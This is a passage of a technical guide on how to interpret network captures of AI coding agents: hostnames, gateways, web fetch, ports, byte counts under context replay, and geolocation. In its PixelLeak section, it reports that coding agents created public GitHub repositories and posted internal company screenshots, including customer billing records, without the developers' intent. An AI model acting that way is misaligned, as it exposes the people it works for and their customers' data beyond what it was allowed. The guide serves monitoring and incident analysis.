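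These lists go out of date quickly. An August 2025 version of Anthropic's list contained three hosts: `api.anthropic.com`, `statsig.anthropic.com` for metrics and `sentry.io` for errors. By May 2026 the list had seven hosts and no longer included the Statsig and Sentry ones, although Claude Code still sent error reports to Sentry. An analyst who relied on the newer list alone would flag Sentry as unknown. Datadog is another example. It appeared in McCanna's first capture, and when he decrypted the traffic he found usage metrics going to `http-intake.logs.us5.datadoghq.com`. Anthropic's page for the desktop app lists a different Datadog host, for performance timing. A host's absence from a list is a reason to look further, but it is weak evidence of a leak.

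A hostname can also suggest the wrong purpose for a connection. Copilot's voice features contact several Azure hosts. GitHub says these connections fetch the model catalogue and the models, and that speech recognition runs on the user's computer. Someone who saw only the hostnames might think the speech was going to Microsoft. If GitHub's account is right, nearly all the bytes should flow towards the user's computer.

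### When a gateway or a cloud company provides the model

Many companies buy access to the model through a cloud company or use a gateway, a server that receives the agents' model calls and forwards them, so that their agents don't contact the vendor directly. The table shows the hosts that Anthropic documents for its desktop app in each case. Claude Code's model calls and login move to the provider in the same way.

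| Source of the model | Host for model calls | Hosts for login |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | `bedrock-runtime.<region>.amazonaws.com` | `sts.amazonaws.com` and others, for some login methods |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | `<region>-aiplatform.googleapis.com` | `oauth2.googleapis.com`, `accounts.google.com` and others |
| Microsoft Foundry | `<resource>.services.ai.azure.com` | `login.microsoftonline.com` |
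| Company gateway | A host that the company chooses | Depends on the gateway |

Someone may be using Claude even if `api.anthropic.com` is missing from the traffic, and the host may appear only because of the blocklist check. A cloud company's host name doesn't identify the agent. Codex also has a built-in setting for Amazon Bedrock, so a router record that shows only Bedrock traffic could come from Claude Code or Codex.

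When an agent sends its requests through a gateway, the workstation's traffic shows only the gateway as their destination. The agent may not have any more information than that. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* notes that Claude Desktop cannot detect where a gateway sends its requests. An investigator needs the gateway's configuration or logs to find out which company received the prompts.

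Even without a gateway, the visible destination may not be the final recipient. In mid-2026, Anthropic's data page stated that requests to Claude through Microsoft Foundry went on to Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic's newer documentation distinguishes models hosted on Azure from models hosted by Anthropic. The workstation connects to a Microsoft host name in both cases, so a company that needs to know who processes its code has to check its contract or deployment settings.

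Codex users can change where model calls go by setting `openai_base_url`. OpenAI gives the example `us.api.openai.com`, for customers whose data has to stay in a particular region. A rule that matches only `api.openai.com` would miss it. If the model runs on the same machine, the calls go to `localhost`. Codex ignores these settings in a project's configuration file and prints a warning, so a cloned repository can't redirect the model calls that way. If Codex contacts an unfamiliar model host, the user's own configuration file is the first place to check.

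### Web search and web fetch

Claude Code has one tool for searching the web and another for reading a page. A search adds almost nothing to the list of destinations, while reading a page usually adds the site's name.

The search tool sends its query to Anthropic's search service, which returns titles and links. Anthropic's *Tools reference* states that one call may trigger up to eight searches, but these run on the server, so the workstation doesn't contact a search engine or any of the sites in the results. Anthropic's desktop app documentation adds that queries and results travel over the same path as the model calls, so search needs no additional firewall rule. This fits Li and colleagues' measurements. A search query can contain confidential details, such as an internal error message, without producing a new destination in the traffic.

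A web fetch happens mostly on the workstation:

1. Claude Code sends the site's host name to `api.anthropic.com` for the blocklist check. It skips this step if it has checked the same name in the past five minutes or if the user has turned the check off.
2. The workstation looks up the site's address and opens an HTTPS connection to it. If the link began with `http`, the tool changes it to `https`.
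3. Claude Code converts the page to plain Markdown text and cuts it off if it is very long.
4. It sends the text to a small, fast model with a question about the page. For most fetches, the main model receives only the answer.

The text of the page therefore crosses the network twice, first from the site to the workstation and then from the workstation to the model's provider. Fetching a long public document increases the bytes sent, even though no project file has left the machine. The tool caches each page for 15 minutes by default, so a second fetch of the same page within that time may not appear in the capture.

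Because the connection starts on the workstation, the request reaches the site from the user's IP address. McCanna points out that, for the same reason, the tool can reach servers that Anthropic cannot, such as an internal wiki. A monitor at the internet router might not record a connection to the wiki, since it never leaves the office. The text of the wiki page would then go to the model in step 4, inside what looks like an ordinary model call.

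The rule about searches has exceptions. Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock doesn't offer the server-side search tool and that users who want another search provider can add an MCP server. Claude Desktop has a built-in alternative that runs on the user's device and connects to `api.search.brave.com`, `api.tavily.com` or `api.exa.ai`, depending on the configuration. If one of these names appears in a capture, someone has probably configured a separate search service, which also receives the queries.

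Other agents differ in how many requests they send to read a page. Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, set up a documentation site and asked nine coding agents to read a page from it, three times each. Claude Code and four others sent one request. Cursor and Antigravity sent two, starting with a short probe. Junie sent three. Cline sent four because it also searched for machine-readable descriptions of the site's interface. The counts were the same in all three trials, but they come from a single simple site.

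In Borysenko's results, Cline and Junie fetched the page with curl, so a process log may list the connection under curl rather than the agent. Aider and OpenCode used a headless browser, which runs the scripts on a page. On a commercial site, those scripts could contact advertising or analytics companies without any instruction from the developer or the model.

### What the port adds

A port number tells the receiving machine which of its services a connection is for. Only the server's port is informative here, because the workstation picks its own more or less at random. By convention, each common protocol has a fixed port:

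| Server port | Usual protocol | Likely reason in an agent session |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | SSH | git fetching or pushing code; a remote shell |
| 53 | DNS | Unencrypted name lookups |
| 80 | HTTP without encryption | Package downloads, certificate checks |
| 443 | HTTPS | Almost everything else |
| 4317, 4318 | OpenTelemetry | Logs for a company's own collector |

Knowing that a connection uses port 443 does little to identify its purpose. Anthropic states that all the traffic it lists for its desktop app, including model calls, login, updates and crash reports, is HTTPS on port 443. Fetching a web page or uploading data elsewhere would normally use the same port. Port 443 doesn't prove that the traffic is HTTPS either, since a server can offer any protocol on any port. For example, GitHub accepts SSH connections on port 443 for users whose network blocks port 22.

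Port 22 is more informative. If the address belongs to GitHub and the program is git's SSH helper, the agent is almost certainly exchanging code with a repository. The port doesn't show which repository, or whether git is fetching or pushing.

Traffic on port 53 is useful mainly for the domain names it contains. The resolver's address also matters, because a company's DNS log will be incomplete if an agent's child process sends queries to a resolver other than the company's own. Encrypted DNS uses either port 853 or port 443, where it is hard to distinguish from other HTTPS traffic.

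Port 80 deserves attention because HTTP has no encryption, so anyone on the path can read the content. Some programs use it for ordinary reasons. They contact certificate authorities to check whether a certificate is still valid, and these checks normally use plain HTTP because an encrypted connection would itself need a certificate to check. Ubuntu's package manager also uses HTTP by default and relies on digital signatures to detect tampering. These reasons don't apply to sending source code, which would be exposed in transit.

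Zargarov, a security researcher at the content-delivery and security company Akamai, found that the VS Code extension CodeAudit AI sends pasted text, project details and login tokens over plain HTTP. The extension offers AI code reviews, but it also watches every edit. When the user pastes more than about 50 characters, it uploads the text with the file name, the project's path and a user identifier. It does this even if the user hasn't requested a review, and it skips the consent check that the review commands use. At startup, when the Git branch changes and at scheduled times, it also sends details of the project, including its directory structure and the address of its remote repository.

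Zargarov acknowledges that some of this could support legitimate features, such as searching for similar code. But the code was sent unencrypted, so anyone who controlled a network between the developer and the server could have read it. The developer could also have read it in a packet capture.

The address would have been much less helpful. Zargarov lists 65.1.14.40 as the indicator for the extension, and a lookup leads to Amazon's cloud. A connection log would not have singled out CodeAudit AI either, because VS Code's extensions share a process. Searching a capture for readable HTTP on every port makes sense, because an HTTP server can run on any of them. If the extension had used HTTPS, a monitor would have shown only short connections from VS Code to a rented Amazon server. The developer using VS Code might still have noticed that each connection followed a paste.

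### A familiar name and someone else's account

Even if every step has worked and the capture shows git connecting to `github.com`, a host the employer approves, it doesn't show whose repository received the data. Most shared services use the same host name for every tenant (the customer account that controls the data), so an approved provider's domain can receive data for an account the employer doesn't control.

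Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that researchers at Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public repositories, a leak called PixelLeak. Developers at more than 300 organisations had published the images through their agents, mostly without meaning to. The images showed customers' billing records and unreleased features, among other things. In 93% of cases, employees had created the repositories under their own usernames.

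Developers had asked the agents to show that a user interface change worked. GitHub accepts image attachments for code reviews only through the browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some of them put screenshots in public repositories. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent created a public repository in a developer's personal account and posted images of a utility company's billing records. The security team missed it because the agent ran on the developer's laptop and the repository was outside the manufacturer's GitHub organisation. The images were still online when Glow Labs contacted the manufacturer.

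Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the model Opus 5 on a test version of Minesweeper. The agent reasoned that the images needed to be hosted publicly and created a repository for them. This single test shows that the behaviour can arise without a malicious instruction, but not how often it does. Glow Labs counted only images it could find publicly, so the true number may be higher.

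In a network monitor, these uploads would have looked like normal work. Employees push code to GitHub all day, and the domain name, IP address and port are the same whoever owns the repository. An employer can't simply block `github.com`, because GitHub lists it as necessary for logging in to Copilot. There is better evidence in the agent's local transcript, which should contain the commands that created the repository, and on GitHub, where the account's owner can see the repository.

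Some services identify the customer in the host name. Companies that use GitHub's separate enterprise domain have their own subdomain of `ghe.com`, so a push to plain `github.com` from such a company stands out. Microsoft Foundry's host names begin with the name of the customer's resource. Copilot uses different host names for individual, business and enterprise plans so that an employer can block personal subscriptions on its network. These names identify the type of plan but not the company that pays for it. `api.anthropic.com` and Amazon's Bedrock host names don't show whether an account is personal or belongs to a company.

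The content of a connection stays hidden even when the destination's tenant is known for certain. A blocklist check and a model call containing a lot of source code both go to `api.anthropic.com` on port 443, and the main visible difference is how much data the workstation sent.

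## Reading byte counts

A monitor may report that an agent sent 12 MB to `api.anthropic.com` in an afternoon. To interpret that figure, a developer needs to know which bytes the monitor counted and how many times the agent sent the same content. The choice of which bytes to count usually changes a large total by a few per cent, but resending the same content can make the total more than twenty times larger.

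### What a tool counts

A request passes through several layers of software on its way out, and each layer adds bytes. TLS divides the request body, or application payload, into records of up to 16 KB and adds about 22 bytes to each. TCP and IP then divide the records into packets, usually of up to 1,500 bytes, of which 40 to 72 bytes are headers. The receiving computer confirms what has arrived by sending acknowledgements, small packets that contain only headers. TCP resends any packet that is not acknowledged.

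The table follows a 1 MB request body through these layers. It assumes TLS 1.3 and IPv4, with 52 bytes of headers per packet.

| What the tool counts | Bytes sent |
|---|---|
| Request body | 1,000,000 |
| TLS records (62 records) | 1,001,364 |
| IP packets (692 packets) | 1,037,348 |
| IP packets, if 7 of them have to go out twice | 1,047,848 |

An interception proxy reports a byte count close to the first row. A per-process counter is often closer to the second row, and a router's flow record is often closer to the third or fourth. Two tools can therefore differ by 5% on the same upload without either being wrong.

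The gap is much wider for short messages. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) describes a testbed that a working group of 3GPP, the mobile network standards body, uses to measure AI traffic. In one experiment, a test program sent short tasks to a personal assistant agent on the same machine. The tasks averaged 144 bytes at the application layer, but the packet capture contained 3,817 bytes per task in that direction, about 27 times as many. The larger figure includes headers, acknowledgements and retransmissions. If a flow has sent only 3 or 4 KB, nearly all of that may be overhead.

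When two tools' byte counts differ by much more than 5%, the tools are probably not measuring the same traffic. A tool that adds up every network interface counts some data twice. If an agent sends 11 MB to a gateway program on the same laptop and the gateway forwards it to the vendor, the tool may report 22 MB. A VPN can have the same effect, because the data crosses both the VPN's virtual interface and the real one. Units cause a smaller but common discrepancy, because 5 GB is 4.66 GiB and some programs print "GB" for either.

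A packet capture on the workstation can also record packets that never existed on the wire. Many network cards split data into packets themselves, so the capture may show one huge packet where the card sends 45 normal ones. *MINT* (Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues, 2026), a study based on nearly 10,000 captured AI sessions, reports distorted sizes or timing in 11.5% of client-side packets. Turning this feature off eliminated the oversized packets. Byte totals are off by about 3%, because the capture misses only the extra headers.

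### Upload and download

The relevant measure of what left the machine is the number of bytes sent, not the combined total of bytes sent and received. An agent that installs a project's dependencies and calls the model a few times might receive 300 MB and send 2 MB. A separate 20 MB upload would raise the combined total by only 7%, but it would increase the bytes sent elevenfold, from 2 MB to 22 MB.

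The ratio of bytes sent to bytes received can also help to identify the kind of traffic, though AI services produce almost every possible ratio. In the 3GPP measurements it ranges over more than six orders of magnitude, from 0.000075 for generating images to several hundred for uploading videos to a model. The agent scenarios fall in between:

| Traffic | Sent per turn | Received per turn | Ratio |
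|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant, local task connection, application payload | 144 B | 20,230 B | 0.007 |
| The same connection in the packet capture | 3,817 B | 49,981 B | 0.076 |
| Personal assistant, internet traffic in the packet capture | 175,649 B | 353,972 B | 0.50 |
| Messages between agents, in the packet capture | 1,931 B | 4,084 B | 0.47 |

For the 144-byte task, the assistant sent about 176 KB to the internet, because its model requests also contained the system prompt, the tool definitions and the conversation so far. Bouazizi adds that the figures come from one agent program, averaged over 200 turns under ten simulated network conditions. That program was a personal assistant, so a coding agent may behave differently.

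Even with all the context it sent, the assistant received twice as much data as it sent. 3GPP's draft report describes agent traffic as upload-heavy in an initial finding, but Bouazizi points out that the network measurements don't support this. Streaming probably explains part of the result. A model produces its answer in tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and the server sends small pieces of the answer as they become ready, each wrapped in labels and other metadata. In the 3GPP tests of streamed chat, each output token took up 398 to 440 bytes. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer, or about 4 KB of English text, arrives as roughly 400 KB, so the number of bytes received is a poor measure of how much the model wrote.

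A coding agent can easily reverse the ratio. Late in a long session, it may send a 300 KB request and receive a 50-token command, which would be about 20 KB at the same rate. In that call, the agent sends 15 times as many bytes as it receives, without any file upload.

The ratio for a whole session can depend on a single event. Nguyen and colleagues included Claude Code and Codex in their study, but only for a qualitative comparison. They gave the agent one data science task, which produced 24 prompts over 15 minutes. The prompts went out at moderate rates, similar to those of ordinary text chats. The agent also downloaded one large file, but otherwise the responses arrived more slowly than in a streamed chat. The session's total traffic would have been mostly download, even though many of the model calls may have been upload-heavy. Across the study, the share of downloaded bytes in a given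 phase ranged from 0% to 100%, while industry reports give a single average of 74%.

For this reason it is better to calculate the ratio for each destination, and for each flow if possible. A file upload then tends to stand out, because the server usually returns only a short confirmation. The ratio stays finite because acknowledgements count as received bytes. If the server acknowledges every second packet of the 1 MB upload in the first table, it returns 18 KB of headers, and the packet capture shows a ratio of about 58.

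### What context replay costs

Context replay is the main reason why an agent's upload total is hard to interpret. *Intercepting and Decoding Claude Code API Calls Using MITM Proxy*, a C# Corner tutorial, shows the effect in decrypted traffic. A one-sentence question to Claude Code about which test framework a project used produced an 80 KB request. Most of the fixed part consisted of tool definitions. The request also contained the system prompt and the full text of `CLAUDE.md`, a developer's file of standing instructions for the agent. A follow-up instruction to run the tests and fix any failures produced four successive requests of 80, 95, 110 and 130 KB. Each contained everything in the one before, plus the latest command and its output.

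A short formula gives the total. Suppose the first request has *B* bytes, each later request is *g* bytes longer than the previous one, and the task takes *n* calls. Call number *k* then sends *B* + (*k* − 1)*g* bytes. Adding up all the calls gives *n* copies of *B*, plus *g* multiplied by 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1). That sum equals *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so:

**total upload = *nB* + *g* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2**

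If an agent's first request is 80 KB and each later request is 10 KB larger than the one before, the agent uploads 11 MB over 40 calls. The initial size contributes 40 × 80 KB = 3.2 MB, and the growth contributes 10 KB × 40 × 39 / 2 = 7.8 MB.

Very little of this is distinct content. The last request contains the whole conversation and is 80 + 39 × 10 = 470 KB long, so the agent has sent the equivalent of that request 23 times. Even 470 KB overstates how much of the project left the machine, because it includes the vendor's instructions and tool definitions, and the model's earlier answers, which came from the server.

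Many small repositories are under 11 MB, so a report that an agent "uploaded more data than the entire repository contains" may accurately describe an ordinary session.

Because of the second term, doubling the example to 80 calls more than triples the upload, to 38 MB. The tutorial's four requests grew by 15 to 20 KB per call rather than 10 KB, and at that rate 40 calls would upload 15 to 19 MB.

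The formula also roughly matches a benchmark in InfoQ's *Stateful Continuation for AI Agents*, which simulated coding tasks against OpenAI's models. With full replay, requests grew from 2 KB to 38 KB over ten calls. The formula predicts a total of 200 KB per task, and the measured average was 176 KB. Some tasks took fewer than ten calls, which would lower the average. These totals are much smaller than a real agent's because the benchmark's instructions and tool definitions took up only about 2 KB.

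Under replay, content that enters the conversation early adds a lot to the upload total. A 10 KB `CLAUDE.md` accounts for 400 KB over 40 calls. Images add much more. The request body is text, so a client has to encode a screenshot as characters, usually in base64, which turns every 3 bytes into 4. A 1.5 MB screenshot becomes 2 MB of text, and if 20 more calls follow, the agent uploads another 40 MB. A developer who pasted one image could easily mistake this for a bulk transfer of files.

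Splitting the work among several conversations reduces the total sent. If four subagents make ten calls each, with the same *B* and *g*, each conversation sends 1.25 MB and the total is 5 MB instead of 11 MB.

Caching at the server doesn't reduce the upload. Model providers store the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when the next request starts the same way. Bolin explains that this makes the model's computation grow in proportion to the conversation's length rather than its square, but the client still has to send the full text so that the server can match it to the cache. Bouazizi makes the same point about the 3GPP measurements. The vendor's usage records can therefore seem inconsistent with the network monitor's byte counts. In a token log that C# Corner examined, a session's second request contained only about 300 new tokens and 12,203 cached ones, but the client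 had to upload the text for all of them.

### Which clients replay in full

The same 40 calls produce very different totals depending on the client. The table uses *B* = 80 KB and *g* = 10 KB.

| What the client does | Total upload |
|---|---|
| Replays the full conversation | 11 MB |
| Replays it, but replaces the history with a 20 KB summary after call 20 | 7.7 MB |
| Replays it, with each request compressed to 40% of its size | 4.4 MB |
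| Relies on the server to keep the conversation, but loses the connection once, after call 30 | 840 KB |
| Relies on the server throughout | 470 KB |

Claude Code is in the first group, judging by the growing requests in the tutorial. This fits InfoQ's spring 2026 comparison of coding agents, which lists Claude Code as using Anthropic's ordinary HTTP interface. The comparison also lists Cursor, Windsurf and OpenCode as HTTP-based, but that doesn't prove that they replay earlier content, because an HTTP client can send only new content if it lets the server store earlier responses.

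Codex now mostly relies on the server to keep the earlier conversation and refers to it with a short identifier, using the WebSocket mode that Yu and Nathan describe. In InfoQ's benchmark, this cut the average upload per task by 82%, from 176 KB to 32 KB. The benchmark used simulated tool outputs and ran each configuration only three times, so the exact percentage may not carry over to real projects, but any long conversation should show a large reduction. Download fell much less, from 485 KB to 343 KB, so the ratio of bytes sent to bytes received dropped from 0.36 to 0.09 even though the agents were doing the same work.

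Cline, another coding agent, also used this mode in spring 2026, but only with OpenAI's models. InfoQ described the mode as an advantage that only OpenAI offered, but xAI's *Advanced API Usage* now describes a WebSocket mode that works the same way. Any developer using xAI's models can choose it, so its availability doesn't prove that a particular client, such as Grok Build, uses it.

A client that relies on the server can still replay occasionally. If the connection breaks and the server has not stored the conversation permanently, the server no longer recognises the identifier, and according to OpenAI the client has to send the full context again. In the example, the call after the break sends 380 KB instead of 10 KB, which looks like a sudden upload on a graph of bytes over time.

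When a conversation gets long, the client shortens it, a step called compaction. Bolin describes how Codex automatically replaces the history with a smaller set of items once the token count passes a limit. The request for the summary may have to contain the old conversation again. In the table's example, this adds 280 KB, after which requests drop back to 100 KB and start growing again.

In January 2026, Conger (2026), in *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/codex-api*, added request compression to Codex as an optional feature for users who log in with ChatGPT. Conger included a log line in which a request shrank from 28,914 to 11,485 bytes, about 40% of its original size. OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample configuration for Codex, now lists `enable_request_compression = true` among the available features but does not state that this is the default. A developer can check whether requests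 are being compressed by comparing the length of a decompressed request body in an interception proxy with the bytes in a packet capture.

For agents that these comparisons leave out, such as GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, a simple test is to give the agent a task with many steps and plot the bytes sent for each model call. Steadily rising values indicate replay. Roughly constant values suggest that the server keeps the conversation, and a sudden drop in a rising series is probably compaction. The test works best with one conversation at a time, because the byte count for a shared connection would combine several conversations.

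### When bytes sent and file sizes differ

For traffic other than model calls, people often compare the size of an upload with the size of a project folder. The two rarely match, for four common reasons.

Compression makes the upload smaller than the files. At the ratio in the Codex log, 10 MB of source code would leave as about 4 MB. Screenshots, videos and archives are already compressed, so a 10 MB archive leaves as roughly 10 MB.

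Deduplication means the client sends only the pieces the server doesn't already have. Suppose a client divides a 100 MB project into 100 pieces and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, for each. The first upload sends 100 MB. The next day, the developer edits files in two of the pieces, and the client uploads 2 MB plus about 3 KB of hashes. An observer who started capturing that day sees only a 2 MB upload, but the server now holds the entire current version. `git push` similarly sends only the objects that the remote repository lacks.

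Chunking splits one large file into several smaller requests. A client might send a 100 MB archive as 25 pieces of 4 MB, each over its own connection. A search for flows larger than 10 MB would miss the upload. Adding up the bytes by program and destination over an hour would show the full 100 MB.

Retries make the number of bytes sent larger than the files. If a 200 MB upload fails twice at 90% and then succeeds, and the client starts from the beginning each time, the workstation sends 180 + 180 + 200 = 560 MB and the server ends up with one copy. If the third attempt had also failed, the monitor might still have shown more than 500 MB sent, and the server might hold no complete copy. According to OpenAI, Codex also retries a failed model request up to four times by default, so a 300 KB request could account for 1.5 MB during an outage. These retries are separate from TCP's retransmissions,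 which repeat single packets and usually add only a few per cent.

### Volume as an upper limit

A byte count is most useful for ruling things out. If a project is 60 MB after strong compression, and a capture shows that the workstation sent 3 MB in total during a session, the workstation can't have sent the whole project in that time.

This argument holds only if the capture includes every program the agent started and every route out of the machine, since a missed `git push` would invalidate it. The server also must not already hold most of the project, because deduplication lets the client skip data the server already has. Finally, the upload must be compared with the project's compressed size. At the Codex ratio, 3 MB of traffic could contain about 7.5 MB of source code, so a developer who compared it with the uncompressed size of a 5 MB folder would wrongly conclude that the folder was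 too big to have been uploaded.

If the client replays its conversation without compaction, the largest request contains everything in the conversation, so its size is a tighter limit on the content sent in model calls than the total size of all the requests. In the 40-call example, the limit falls from 11 MB to 470 KB. The developer still has to add any traffic to other destinations or from other programs.

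Volume can also show that a large amount of data left the machine, though not what the data was. In one capture of Grok Build, the client uploaded 5.10 GiB, while its model calls accounted for 192 KB. Protocol overhead could not plausibly explain a difference that large.

A smaller mismatch takes some calculation. Suppose the agent renamed a variable, made 12 model calls and sent 150 MB. With the values used above, 12 calls with full replay should upload about 1.6 MB. Reaching 150 MB by replay alone would take about 166 calls, so the developer can look for another explanation, such as screenshots in the conversation, a project index, a `git push` with large files or a side upload. The estimate depends on *B* and *g*, which a developer should measure for their own agent, but no realistic values would bring 12 calls of text to 150 MB.

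A byte count doesn't show which files an agent sent. A 200 KB upload could be ten source files, a long test log or a list of 5,000 customers at 40 bytes each. Even an upload size that fits the task is weak evidence that the agent sent only what the task required, because it could have sent an unrelated file of similar size.

Short secrets are the hardest to detect from byte counts. An access key may be only 40 bytes long. In an 80 KB request, that is 0.05% of the bytes, and even if the client replays the key in 40 calls, it adds only 1.6 KB to an 11 MB session. Two runs of the same task will usually differ by more than that because the model words its answers differently or runs one more command. A developer who suspects that a key has left the machine needs to read the content of the requests or, more safely, replace the key.

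## Reading geography

Many network monitors show a country next to each connection or draw the connection on a map. IP packets contain no location, so the monitor looks up the server's address in a geolocation database. If a developer in Frankfurt sees an agent send 12 MB to Singapore, the evidence for Singapore is usually a single database entry, which may be wrong. Even a correct entry only gives the location of the machine that accepted the connection, and the model may run somewhere else.

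### How an address gets a location

The companies that sell these databases combine several sources, including registry records, routing data, location feeds from network operators and latency measurements (Marques and Gasser, 2026, *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*).

Five regional registries distribute IP addresses, each in its own part of the world. ARIN covers North America, for example, and RIPE NCC covers Europe and the Middle East. Each registry records the name and usually the postal address of the organisation that holds each block of IP addresses. The postal address shows where the organisation receives mail, but its servers can be anywhere.

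*WHEREIS* (Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser, 2026) used latency measurements from October 2024 to check the locations of 62,084 IPv4 blocks against their registration records. For 98.2% of the blocks, the holder's postal address and the servers were both in the registry's region. The test compared only the five registry regions, so a French company's server in Poland would have passed. ARIN told the researchers of an extreme case in which a hosting company uses ARIN addresses in a Tokyo data centre for a customer in Estonia. ARIN doesn't consider such a mismatch a breach of its policy.

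Operators can provide a better location by publishing a geofeed, a plain text file that lists their address blocks with a country, region and city. The registry record links to the file. For example, the line `207.145.6.0/24,SG,,Singapore,` places 256 addresses in Singapore. *Geoflaw* (Gasser and Beverly, 2026) counted more than 5,000 geofeeds in November 2026, covering nearly 335 million IPv4 addresses, about 8% of all possible ones.

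A geofeed is only the operator's claim about where its addresses are. None of the files that Gasser and Beverly downloaded had the optional cryptographic signature that would authenticate it, and 12–20% of the links failed in any given week. They also found about 3,800 blocks for which different feeds gave conflicting cities, regions or countries. One is the Singapore block above, which another feed from the same operator places in Sydney. That feed also contains a malformed line that was probably meant to say Hong Kong. Under the standard, the feed from the most recently changed registry record takes precedence, which favours Singapore, but a database that used the other feed would place the block in Australia.

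A database provider merges these sources into a table with one location for each range of addresses. *Geofeed Adoption and Authentication* (2025) points out that entries can go out of date when an internet provider renumbers its network. IPinfo publishes a new version of its database every day, MaxMind on weekdays, IP2Location twice a month and DB-IP once a month. A monitor that comes with its own copy of a database may be much further behind.

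### Testing a location with latency

Of these sources, latency is the one that a developer can most easily check independently. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A packet has to reach the server and a reply has to come back, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds:

**distance to the server ≤ about 100 · *t* km**

Suppose a database lists a server in Singapore, but a developer in Frankfurt measures a round trip of 8 ms. The server that replied is within about 800 km of Frankfurt. Singapore is about 10,300 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 103 ms, and the database is wrong for this server. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the server would have to be within 1,200 km.

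The test takes a few minutes:

1. Copy the server's address from the capture. A new DNS lookup of the host name might return a different server.
2. Send the address 20 or more pings and keep the shortest round trip. Queues and slow equipment can only add time, so the shortest value gives the tightest limit.
3. If the server doesn't answer pings, find the start of the agent's TCP connection in the capture and measure the time between the client's first packet and the server's reply.
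4. Multiply the shortest time in milliseconds by 100 km and compare the result with the distance to the listed location.

Measurements from several places narrow down the area. If the same server also replies to a ping from London in 6 ms, it is within 600 km of London as well as 800 km of Frankfurt. That rules out Berlin, which is too far from London, and Dublin, which is too far from Frankfurt, but Amsterdam, Brussels and Paris remain possible. RIPE Atlas, a public network of more than 14,000 small measurement devices, lets users send pings from many cities.

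A long delay doesn't show that a server is far away, because cables take detours, routers hold packets in queues, and a weak Wi-Fi signal can add tens of milliseconds. A reply that takes 150 ms could come from a server in the next street. Under the formula, a round trip of 100 ms is consistent with any location in the same half of the Earth, and 200 ms with any location at all. A developer in Frankfurt can therefore use a ping to rule out Singapore as the server's location, but not to confirm it. Confirming it requires a short round trip from a device in or near Singapore.

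If the workstation connects through a company proxy, its TCP connection ends there, so the connection setup time reflects the distance to the proxy, which may be in the same building, rather than to the server. The map will also show the proxy's location, since the workstation never contacts the server's address. A ping may take a different route that avoids the proxy. If the proxy only forwards encrypted traffic, the delay between the ClientHello and the reply still gives a valid limit on the server's distance, because the reply comes from the server. An interception proxy answers the ClientHello itself, so that delay also reflects only the distance to the proxy.

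A VPN lengthens the round trip because packets travel through its server in both directions. A short delay still limits how far away the destination can be, if the destination itself replied, but the limit is looser than without the VPN. The VPN can also change which server the agent uses, since large services usually direct users to a nearby server and judge their location by the VPN's exit. A developer in Frankfurt whose VPN exits in Singapore may actually be sending code to a server in Singapore. Repeating the session with the VPN off would show whether the agent normally connects there.

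### Accuracy for homes, servers and routers

IP geolocation databases locate fixed connections well. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) compared four databases with 37,302 observations from measurement devices and schools at known coordinates in 175 countries. The median error was 3–16 km on fixed connections. On mobile connections it was 179–207 km, partly because mobile operators share addresses among subscribers over large areas. Each database placed fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country.

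The figures for fixed connections may overstate accuracy because many of the observations came from RIPE Atlas devices, whose locations are public. Marques and Gasser warn that a provider could copy those locations. More importantly, home and mobile connections are at the developer's end. The agent's destination is usually a server in a data centre, where the results are much worse.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Leung and Gasser (2026) tested six geolocation databases from four providers against the advertised locations of looking glasses, which are public servers that network operators and hosting companies run so that others can test connections to their networks. They excluded servers whose latency made the advertised location impossible, which left about 2,750 IPv4 and 1,720 IPv6 addresses.

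Marques and Gasser tested a wider range of addresses but didn't know the true locations. They used latency measurements from RIPE Atlas to check whether the location each database gave for an address was physically possible. A wrong location can pass this test, so their percentages are upper limits on accuracy. The table gives the range across databases for each of the three studies.

| Addresses tested | Measure | Result |
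|---|---|---|
| Fixed connections | Median error | 3–16 km |
| Mobile connections | Median error | 179–207 km |
| Hosting servers, IPv4 | Right country | 56–96% |
| Hosting servers, IPv4 | Right city | 16–78% |
| Hosting servers, IPv6 | Right country | 52–69% |
| Hosting servers, IPv6 | Right city | 15–48% |
| Routers, IPv4 | Physically possible location | 79–96% |
| Other destinations, IPv4 | Physically possible location | 97–99% |
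| Other destinations, IPv6 | Physically possible location | 60–69% |

IPinfo's database had the highest result in every range for hosting servers. Among the other databases, the best IPv4 result was 65% for the country and 30% for the city. Leung and Gasser both work for IPinfo, and they used its latency measurements to remove doubtful servers. That step removed only 56 IPv4 addresses, so it can't explain a lead of 31 percentage points, but IPinfo could also have used the looking glasses' public pages to build its database. The ranking has some outside support. Hendriks, Betzer and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at universities, chose IPinfo for *Locating and Enumerating Anycast* because it had been more accurate than other commercial products in an earlier comparison.

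If an agent's servers resemble looking glass servers, a country label from one of the less accurate databases is right little more than half the time, so it helps to know which database a monitor uses. Looking up the address in several databases also helps, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems because providers share many sources.

Traceroute, a tool that lists the routers on the way to a server, can help locate that server. If the last router appears to be in Amsterdam, the server is probably nearby, provided the geolocation database has the correct location for the router. *Overconfident Coordinates* (2026) reports that MaxMind had a location for only 46% of 52,784 addresses that responded in traceroutes, while three other databases covered more than 92%. Operators can also hide their routers from traceroute, and Hendriks and colleagues saw none inside Amazon's network.

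The studies by Nabi, Leung and Marques are preprints, but peer-reviewed work also finds large errors for unusual addresses. Beverly and colleagues looked at blocks in use outside their registry's region. Depending on the registry, DB-IP placed 7–38% of them outside that region, MaxMind up to 47% and IPinfo 65–92%. They suspect that DB-IP and MaxMind still rely on the registry records for many of the rest. (Gasser is an author of this study too.)

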